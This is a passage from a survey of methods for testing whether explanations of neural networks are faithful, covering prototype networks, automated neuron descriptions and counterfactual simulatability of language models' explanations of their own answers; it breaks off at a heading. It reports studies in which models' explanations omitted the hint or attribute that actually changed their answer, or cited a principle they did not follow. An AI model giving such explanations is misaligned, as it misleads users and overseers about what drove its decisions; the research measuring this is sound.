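|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
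| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

OPAL comes second on both scores. LucidPPN has the highest consistency, perhaps because a separate model that finds object parts guides its training. The scores also reveal differences that barely affect accuracy. When Carretero and colleagues removed OPAL's competition between prototypes and the step that keeps only the best match, accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

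Both scores compare prototypes with parts that people have named, so they measure something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. A prototype that responds to yellow feathers anywhere on the bird would have low consistency, even if the explanation correctly showed what the network uses. A network can also score well when its explanations are unfaithful. In Tomczyk and colleagues' tests, Zhu and colleagues' network had a consistency of 63.0 and a stability of 79.3, yet its accuracy fell by 33 points when it had to compute its regions in isolation.

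The scores also apply to a particular trained network rather than to the ProtoPNet design in general. Tomczyk and colleagues' transformer version of ProtoPNet had a stability of 54.6, close to the figure in the table, but a consistency of only 2.5.

### ProtoScore and fidelity by design

Monke and colleagues developed ProtoScore, a benchmark for networks whose prototypes are whole samples, mainly time series such as recordings of heartbeats. Like Schlinge and colleagues, they start from the Co-12 properties. Schlinge and colleagues report 22 metrics separately and test the highlighted regions, but they have no metric for correctness. ProtoScore includes correctness among its nine metrics, which it averages into a total between 0 and 1. Monke and colleagues leave out completeness because, they argue, the design already guarantees it.

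ProtoScore measures correctness with a fidelity score. A decoder turns each prototype back into an input, the network classifies that input, and the tester counts how often a data point gets the same output as its prototype.

Monke and colleagues state that, for built-in prototypes, this fidelity depends only on how well the decoder reconstructs inputs, because the prototype otherwise reflects the model's behaviour exactly. Their own measurements suggest that other factors also matter. On ECG200, a set of normal and abnormal heartbeats, fidelity ranged from 0.69 to 1.00 across ten trained models. The MSP method scored 1.00 in the three models with the highest validation errors (1.04, 0.78 and 0.36), but 0.86 and 0.96 in the two with the lowest (0.30 and 0.28). If fidelity depended only on reconstruction, the models with lower errors should have scored higher, assuming that validation error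 reflects how well the models reconstruct inputs.

Even with a perfect decoder, the nearest prototype may not match the network's prediction if the network weighs its distances to several prototypes, as in the typical design that Monke and colleagues describe. A heartbeat might be closest to a normal prototype but only slightly further from two abnormal ones, which together decide the output. Someone shown only the nearest prototype would then expect the wrong prediction.

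ProtoScore requires the network's training data, so its fidelity score is not measured on held-out data. It also includes no baseline. A network that classified every heartbeat as normal would score 1.00, because every data point would have the same output as its prototype.

The total can also hide low fidelity. MSP had fidelities of 0.86 to 1.00 and totals of 0.56 to 0.64. The other method, MAP, had fidelities of 0.69 to 0.88 but higher totals, 0.65 to 0.68. Someone who chose by the total would pick MAP, even though its prototypes match the model's outputs less often. Monke and colleagues warn that a high total can mask poor correctness, and advise users to look at the individual scores.

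### Five levels of testing in medical imaging

Few studies test faithfulness, even in medicine, where a misleading explanation could affect a diagnosis. Le and colleagues found 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging and analysed 101 of them closely. Only 26 of the 101 explain predictions by showing image parts or whole cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful. The rest show a few hand-picked images, check whether heatmaps overlap with lesions that experts marked, or score the prototypes themselves. Le and colleagues chose the 101 largely because they introduced new methods, so the proportions may differ in routine applications.

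They propose testing prototype explanations at five levels:

1. **Prototype branch and prediction.** Some networks combine prototypes with other information. Switch off the prototype branch and measure how much the prediction changes.
2. **Region and prototype.** Remove the highlighted region and check whether the prototype's similarity falls.
3. **Prototype and prediction.** Remove the prototype and check whether the prediction changes.
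4. **Prototype and clinical concept.** Ask experts to rate the prototype, or compare it with their annotations, to see whether it has a clinical meaning.
5. **Explanation and clinician.** Test whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

Levels 2 and 3 concern faithfulness, and passing one does not imply passing the other. In a pure ProtoPNet, arithmetic is enough to check much of level 3, because removing a prototype changes each class score by exactly the prototype's weight for that class times its similarity. In the earlier example, removing the cardinal's strongest prototype lowers the cardinal's score from 2.87 to 0.47 and raises the tanager's from −1.10 to 0.10. The prediction stays the same, but the margin shrinks from 3.97 to 0.37. Level 2 can't be checked this way, because the similarity comes from a deep network that may have used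 the whole image.

Of the four studies that tested faithfulness, only the one by Gautam and colleagues worked at level 2. It replaced the pixels that a heatmap marked as unimportant and checked whether the similarity held. Le and colleagues place the other three, which checked how the prediction changed, at level 3. Wei and colleagues removed the most important parts of brain scans first, Djoumessi and colleagues kept only the patches most similar to the prototypes, and Nauta and colleagues added artefacts to images and switched off prototypes. None of the 26 studies covers both levels. Only one reached level 5, in which clinicians estimated gestational age from ultrasound.

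A prototype can pass levels 2 and 3 but fail level 4 when the network has learned a shortcut, such as relying on a text marker on an X-ray, and the explanation correctly shows it. Le and colleagues suggest training a network on images with a planted marker and counting how often the prototypes respond to it, but they caution that this measures reliance on the marker, not whether the explanations are faithful. A tester could also remove the marker from held-out images. If the predictions change but the displayed patches never included the marker, the explanation has left out something the network used.

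## Descriptions of neurons tested on unseen text

A viewer of a ProtoPNet explanation has to guess what the network recognised in a patch. Some explanations of language models state such a guess in words. For example, "responds to words about law" describes a single unit among hundreds of thousands. It implies that, in a new text, the unit will be active at "verdict" and inactive at "banana", which a tester can check by running the text through the model.

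A neuron is a unit that computes one number, its activation, at each token (a word or part of a word). Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also describe features. To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, which is similar to a transcoder, to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions out of a large set. Each direction is a feature and also has an activation at each token.

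### Predicting activations from a sentence

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the writing and the testing of descriptions. Their explained model was GPT-2 XL, and GPT-4 did the rest. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, summarise the steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from its training data and record the neuron's activation at every token.
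2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the strongest activations, and ask it for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and other excerpts, without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

If aᵢ is the true activation at token i, sᵢ the predicted one, and ā and s̄ their averages:

score = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²)

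A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Suppose the text is "The judge read the verdict aloud" and GPT-4 predicts 10 for "judge" and "verdict" and 0 for the other four words. If the true activations are 6 and 8 for those two words and 0 elsewhere, the score is 0.985. If the neuron responds only to "verdict", the score is still 0.63, although the description is too broad.

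The correlation is more lenient than R² because it ignores the scale of the predictions. A score of 0.8 means the predictions would explain 64% of the variance in the activations after the best rescaling.

### Scores for 307,200 neurons

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in the layers they studied. The company reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Scores were lower when the model being explained was larger, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

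Neurons may be the wrong units to describe. In *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for combinations of neurons that were easy to describe, and these averaged 0.718. The search optimised the score itself, but the large gap suggests that much of the difficulty came from the neurons rather than GPT-4's writing.

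Lee and colleagues later repeated the scoring with GPT-3.5 making the predictions. Randomly chosen neurons averaged about 0.12. Neurons that had scored above 0.35 in the original study averaged 0.23, even with new descriptions by GPT-4. The weaker predictor probably caused some of this drop. But choosing neurons for their high scores also favors those that scored high partly by chance, and such scores tend to fall when measured again.

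### Why strongly activating text flatters a description

Most neurons activate on few tokens, so a few random excerpts may contain no activation to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mix of five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. Descriptions score higher on this test if they cover the strongest cases, but rarely score lower if they cover too much.

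*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The strongly activating excerpts all contain "2000", so the description predicts them correctly. Only an excerpt with "2001" would reveal the mistake. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including one, so the description will almost certainly get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

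Huang and colleagues tested neuron descriptions for such mistakes. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8 and asked GPT-3.5 for sentences containing words that fit each description. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated each neuron and checked whether those words fit its description. The neurons were active for 64% of the cases that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active at "Wednesday" in one sentence but not at "Thursday" in another.

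The F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contained information about their neurons, but far less than one would expect from a correlation of 0.8. However, Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which is a strict test for descriptions meant to cover only strong activations.

More detailed descriptions can help, provided that the test text isn't used to write them. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several descriptions, about five on average in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The system scores each description on held-out text, a language model uses the score to revise the description, and this repeats for about five rounds. Revision raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10. But because the scores guide the revisions, measuring how much of the gain is real would require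 a further set of excerpts that played no part in the revision.

### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Predicting a number for every token is expensive. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline using Llama 3.1. In cheaper tests, a language model makes simple judgements instead. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced detection and fuzzing, and FADE, a later evaluation framework, added purity.

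- **Detection** uses whole passages. The language model reads the description and decides which passages activate the feature. The score is the AUC, the probability that an activating passage gets a higher rating than an inactive one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Fuzzing** marks particular tokens in a passage, correctly in some cases and wrongly in others. The language model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The score is again the AUC.
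- **Purity** measures whether strong activations occur only where the description applies. The language model grades how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and the tester discards the unclear ones and ranks the rest by the feature's true activation. The score is the average precision. If the three fitting passages rank first, second and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92.

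Purity has no fixed chance level, because a random ranking scores higher when more of the passages fit.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests like detection favour slightly broad descriptions, because narrow ones miss activating passages. The opposite test, in which a language model writes new passages from the description and the explained model is run on them, favours slightly narrow descriptions. It would show that "years 2000 and 2001" is too broad, since the neuron would stay inactive on about half of the new passages.

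The wording can also make a description hard to test. Huang and colleagues note that English speakers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes the end years. Boggust and colleagues write descriptions in a formal notation instead of sentences, which distinguishes an exact string, the forms of a word and a category such as colours. These descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones and shorter, with a median length of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods.

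### How much the scores depend on the test

If a score measures how well someone can describe a feature, it should stay about the same when the test passages change. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this for simulation (the method of Bills and colleagues), detection, fuzzing and purity. They used about 160 to 270 features per experiment from two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and varied four things separately:

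- **Corpus:** the Pile and C4 (both general web text), Wikipedia, or computer code.
- **Draw:** five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most.
- **Explaining model:** Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording:** the original description or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

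ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from test to test. If it is 0.01 and the variance between features is 0.04, the ICC is 0.8, meaning that most of the variation in scores comes from differences between features. If the two values are swapped, the ICC is 0.2. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. An estimate can fall slightly below zero when scores for one feature differ as much as scores for different features. In the table, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

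| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Simulation and detection scores barely change when a description is paraphrased, so they seem to measure its meaning. But the reliability of simulation across draws of passages is about zero. For one feature of Pythia-160M, three of the five draws produced the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. The difference can only come from the passages, and a researcher with a single draw could have reported any of the three scores.

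Fuzzing was unreliable even across paraphrases. Its scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, so there was little difference between features to measure.

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variance. For simulation on Pythia-160M, they attributed 59% to the draw in their main text and 50% in their full table. Researchers often use these scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs, but the design accounted for less than 7%. The shares in the full table add up to about 100% without including differences between features, so they seem to divide only the variance from the pipeline and the design.

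The draw also shifted the average over all features. The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus-8B. Independent random selections should not produce nearly the same pattern in two unrelated models. Perhaps each draw took passages from the same positions in every feature's list of 100. If so, part of the instability came from how this experiment selected passages, and selecting them independently for each feature would reduce it.

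The order of the features was also unstable, which a shift shared by all features can't explain. For simulation, the ten best features in one draw and the ten best in another shared less than one feature on average, about what chance would give. Someone who picks the best-described features for closer study should therefore expect a different list from the next draw.

Van der Ben and colleagues' simulation test may have been noisier than Bills and colleagues' original. They define it at the level of tokens, but in their published prompt they ask for one number per passage. With ten passages, correlations between unrelated numbers typically vary by about 0.33 around zero. Bills and colleagues' mixture of ten excerpts provides 640 tokens. The near-zero reliability is therefore strong evidence against small tests, but weaker evidence against simulation in general.

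Average scores varied much less between corpora than between draws. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score ranged from 0.57 on code to 0.71 on the Pile, and the average detection score ranged from 0.66 to 0.69. An average over many features can therefore be informative even when the individual scores are not, if the researcher repeats the draw.

Some differences between corpora may also be real, because a feature can respond to one thing in ordinary text and another in code. One feature's description mentioned bacteria on the Pile and computer viruses on code, and it scored well on both. But this can't easily explain why, when scored by simulation, the ten best features on the Pile and C4 overlapped no more than chance would predict. The experiment also used new descriptions for each corpus, so it doesn't measure how well a description written from the Pile predicts activations on Wikipedia.

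Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5. They call the scoring passages held-out, but their detection test uses the ten most strongly activating passages as positive cases, and the explaining model also received the ten strongest. Unless they separated the two sets, the positive cases reuse the data that produced the description.

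### Descriptions of held-out features

A model that learns to write descriptions needs to be tested on new features as well as new text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features. They inserted a feature's direction into the model as if it were a token and trained the model to produce an existing description of that feature. They then tested it on 1,550 features held out of training, 50 from each layer.

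Another language model scored how closely each new description matched the existing one. The second score was the correlation between the true activations and those simulated from the description, as in Bills and colleagues' method.

| Source of the description | Match with existing description | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3% | 0.41 |
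| Copied from the most similar training feature | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1% | 0.36 |
| Existing description | 100% | 0.43 |

Copying is an important baseline because a held-out feature may closely resemble one in the training set. The trained model closed 43% of the gap between copying and a perfect match. Simulation scores matter more for fidelity than matching the existing descriptions, which are only moderately good at predicting activations. The trained model's descriptions scored slightly higher in simulation than the ones it had learned from.

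Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, and so can learn to explain themselves better than other models. As they also suggest, the advantage may come from similar internal representations. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the explained model, described the features about as well as that model did (77.0% and 0.45). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9% and 0.40, but improved to 74.1% and 0.45 when the researchers first aligned its representations with those of the explained model.

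### Predicting the effect of changing a unit

All these scores concern what activates a unit, not what the unit does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The same description would predict its activations equally well either way.

Bills and colleagues proposed a test that takes the effect into account. It replaces the neuron's activations with those predicted from the description, and measures how far the model's predictions for the next token move from the originals. For comparison, it replaces the activations with their average:

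ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with average activation)

A score of 1 means that the model behaves as if nothing had been replaced, and 0 means that the description does no better than the average. If the predicted activations change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.08, the score is 0.75. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation instead because this test takes a lot of compute, and found it a reasonable substitute.

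Huang and colleagues tested the effects more directly with interchange interventions. For a neuron described as responding to years, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and set the neuron to the value it takes for a different input. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match that input. They found little or no effect, even for the descriptions with the highest scores. However, a model may spread a concept over many neurons, so changing one might do nothing even if its description is right about what activates it.

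Boggust and colleagues use a test from FADE that strengthens a feature while the model continues a random text, then repeats this with the feature removed. A language model judges whether the feature's description matches the continuations. This tests whether the description fits what the feature makes the model write, which may differ from the text that activates the feature.

Li and colleagues trained models to predict the effect of an intervention without running it. They replaced part of Qwen3-8B's internal state for a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" with the state for a sentence about Rome. The trained model had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be. Qwen3-8B was completely right in 5.0% of cases before training and 64.0% after, while a trained Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.1%. The researchers balanced the data so that the answer stayed the same in half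 of the cases, so always predicting the original answer could score up to 50%. Qwen3-8B closed 28% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and Llama-3.1-8B closed only 8%.

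## Language models' explanations of their own answers

A language model can explain its own answers in words. If it predicts that a patient has heart disease, it might add that his age was the deciding factor. This implies that the model should probably answer differently for a much younger man with the same symptoms.

To test whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps predict its other answers, a tester needs a predictor, either a person or a second language model. The predictor sees the first question, the model's answer and a related question, and guesses how the model will answer the related question. The predictor then reads the model's explanation of its first answer and guesses again. The tester asks the model the related question in a separate run and compares its answer with both guesses. The related question is held-out data because the model had not seen it when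 it wrote the explanation. This test measures what researchers call counterfactual simulatability.

### Early tests

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 students to predict the outputs of classifiers. The students made predictions after seeing some examples, then again after seeing the same examples with explanations, and were never tested on the explained examples. The test cases were balanced by whether the classifier was right, so students could not do well by guessing the true answer. Hase and Bansal also required an answer every time, whereas the students who tested Anchors could answer "I don't know".

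Only two of 20 comparisons showed a clear improvement. LIME raised accuracy on income data by 11 points, and a prototype method raised it by 9.5 points when the test cases were edited versions of the explained ones. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

Explanations in words can also give away the answer. If an explanation ends with "so the answer is yes", anyone can predict the output from it, even if the reasons are nonsense. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a metric that controls for this leakage.

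Testing an explanation on a different question avoids the most obvious leaks. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

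Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of related questions on which the answer a reader infers from the explanation matches the model's answer. They left out questions for which the explanation implies no answer. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations.

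When the researchers made the models justify an answer the models had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect very bad explanations. But the researchers did not measure how well readers would have guessed without an explanation, so some of the 80% may come from readers' common sense.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add the missing baseline. Their score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), makes the same correction as for the loan rule:

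NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or one third. A negative score means that the predictor did better without the explanations. Small changes in accuracy have a large effect on NSG when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 95%, one extra percentage point of accuracy raises NSG by 0.2.

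Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven data sets. Six of the data sets are tables about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The researchers turned each record into a short description and asked a yes-or-no question about it. They paired this with a question about another real record that differed in at most two features. The seventh set, Moral Machines, consists of generated dilemmas about who should die when a self-driving car's brakes fail.

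Five language models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results. The table shows seven of the 18 explained models. The last column gives the share of cases that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
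|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. NSG rose with size among the Qwen models, but not among the proprietary ones. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest NSG.

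No explanation could have brought NSG to 100%, because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and estimated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' explanations fall well short of these scores.

NSG also varied widely between subjects. It was 43% on the diabetes data but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where every Gemma model's explanations made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG on the dilemmas was −30%.

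### Explanations that mislead the predictor

In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued straight ahead and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the same principle implied going straight again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

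The rate of highly misleading explanations probably overstates how often explanations cause the predictors' errors. Mayne and colleagues count every case in which all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation, including any in which all five would have been wrong without it. The predictors' errors are far from independent. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were wrong about 18% of the time on average, and over 40% of those wrong guesses came from cases in which all five were wrong. Either the explanations misled all five in the same way, or the model's answers surprised them all.

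On the income data, changing a person's education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely. Changing their race, sex or age did not, although one might expect models to conceal the influence of such characteristics. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when the person's race and marital status changed, although its explanation had mentioned neither.

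The positive average in this study came from older models, and explanations may not help in harder cases. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, tested Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B on factual questions that included a hint, such as the user's stated preference for one of the options. They selected about 100 questions per model on which the hint had changed the answer. The explanations seldom mentioned the hint, and NSG was −8% for Qwen and −19% for Gemma. Only the Gemma result is clearly below zero, since the 95% interval for Qwen runs from −24% to 4%.

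These questions were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the scores are not typical of the two models. But they do show what happens when an explanation leaves out the main influence on an answer. The predictor probably takes the stated reasons at face value and expects the model to keep its answer.

Luo and colleagues dealt with this by changing the answer to fit the explanation. A second language model deleted everything in the question that the explanation had not cited as an influence, and the first model then answered the edited question. NSG rose to 21% for Qwen and 13% for Gemma. The method removes a hidden influence without anyone needing to identify it first, but the new explanation describes the new answer, so the user doesn't learn what influenced the old one.

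### Explanations written by another model

An explanation can help a predictor without containing anything specific to the model that wrote it. It may list factors that most models would treat as important. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family and excluded predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation.

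| Explained family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was consistently better than one written by another model, by about two to four points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the other models' explanations produced between 88 and 95% of the gain, so most of the predictive value did not depend on which model wrote the explanation.

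In one case, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised that the employee had joined recently, while Claude mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The related question described someone with more education and more years at the company, and the models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted a model's answer to this question when they had that model's own explanation, and were wrong when they had the other model's.

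A reading comprehension test also suggests that much of the benefit of a model's explanation extends to predicting other models' answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a predictor the step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before answering a question about a passage. The predictor then guessed the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised exact matches with Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and with other models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

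One of their examples shows why. The related question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the predictor at first gave a date. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the predictor then correctly guessed that the model would give no answer. This fact is about the passage, so it would help predict the answers of any model that reads carefully.

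In the same experiment, a short justification written after the answer improved predictions of Llama's answers by only 3.2 points. Naming the sentence that had most influenced the answer, according to a feature attribution, improved predictions by 16.9 points, while naming the most influential word made almost no difference. Having another language model rewrite the attribution as a fluent sentence reduced the gain to 1.7 points.

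Mayne and colleagues found the opposite order for the Qwen models, whose explanations to users were more helpful than their longer reasoning. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the relevant factors may have been harder to find in the reasoning. When the questions are about a passage, however, extra detail can include facts relevant to the next question.

### Predictors that solve the task themselves

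Language models are inexpensive to use as predictors, but they may be too good at the explained model's task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), the explained models were text classifiers, such as ones that detect the sentiment of film reviews or a person's occupation. The predictors were four language models with up to about 15 billion parameters. They received examples of a classifier's outputs with explanations, then predicted its outputs for new texts.

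The classifier was right on half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the true label would match it 50% of the time. Yet on several data sets, predictors that were given only the task and the names of the classes matched it more than 70% of the time. To reach 70%, a predictor must match at least 40% of the classifier's wrong answers. Adding examples and explanations usually made little difference.

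The content of the explanations sometimes made no difference to the predictor's score. One method explained a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons by associating dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed academic words, such as "professor" and "faculty", as evidence against that class. The predictor's average score was 71.2% with either explanation.

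Poché and colleagues suspect that predictors mostly solve the classification task themselves, because this is easier than working out how the classifier behaves. The gains were clearest on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictors' own knowledge helped less. The researchers caution that larger models might behave differently, and that the results don't prove the predictors ignored the explanations.

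One remedy is to hide the class names, but this creates a different shortcut. If the classifier's outputs are "Class 0" and "Class 1", a predictor has to learn what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues demonstrate the shortcut with a baseline called classes-as-concepts, which explains every prediction by giving the actual name of the class, for example by associating "Class 0" with "surgeon". The predictor then learns what the hidden label means, but nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. This baseline outscored every real explanation method they tested.

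They recommend including such a baseline whenever testers hide the class names. Testers should also:

- use more cases that the explained model gets wrong;
- choose new or difficult tasks that a predictor cannot easily solve from prior knowledge;
- try several language models as predictors and report each one's results separately;
- repeat the test with enough random selections to get stable estimates, and report the size of the effect as well as its statistical significance.

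### Comparing predictions with and without the explanation

A predictor's ability to solve the task raises its accuracy both with and without the explanation, so subtracting one accuracy from the other keeps that increase from being attributed to the explanation. This is why an NSG of 35% is better evidence than a precision of 80%. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the predictor also sees the model's first answer in both conditions, so an explanation gains nothing by repeating it. The class names are visible from the start, so the explanation can't leak a hidden meaning.

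The subtraction does not remove the benefit of an explanation that helps the predictor solve the task. The fact about the Office of Western Medicine appears only in the condition with the explanation, so it counts towards the gain. The same is true of a hidden class name. Swapping in another model's explanation controls better for general information, and by that measure only a few points of NSG are specific to the explained model.

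A low gain is ambiguous too. If the predictor relies mostly on its own knowledge rather than the explanation, NSG will be close to zero even when the explanation is good.

In Mayne and colleagues' test, predictors that saw no explanations matched the explained models' answers 71% of the time on average. On the six data sets with known answers, a predictor that always gave the true answer would have matched them about 58% of the time, because the explained models were right only that often. The predictors probably relied on the first answer and on expectations that language models share.

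Without explanations, the predictors also often expected the answer to change when it did not, a bias that explanations helped to correct. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, but in only 20% after reading the explanations. If the answer stayed the same in about two thirds of all pairs, this improvement would account for the predictor's entire gain of 11.9 points. An explanation could have this effect by firmly supporting the first answer, whatever its reasons. A predictor that always repeats the first answer would never wrongly expect a change, so its accuracy would be a useful second baseline.

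Stronger predictors gained less from explanations. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%, while Qwen3-32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. The five predictors broadly agreed on which models explained their answers better, so the ranking of those models is more reliable than the percentages.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) limits the shortcut by keeping a related question only if the explained model and the predictor would answer it differently. A predictor that simply solved those questions would mispredict the model's answers.

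Hase and Potts used this test to train models to write more informative reasoning. On the selected questions, accuracy improved by only about two points. The gain was 35 points in a narrower test of whether the reasoning reveals the influence of a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer. This improvement did not extend to cues against an answer. Because the training rewards what the test measures, improvement on kinds of influence that the training did not cover would be more convincing.

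### People and language models as predictors

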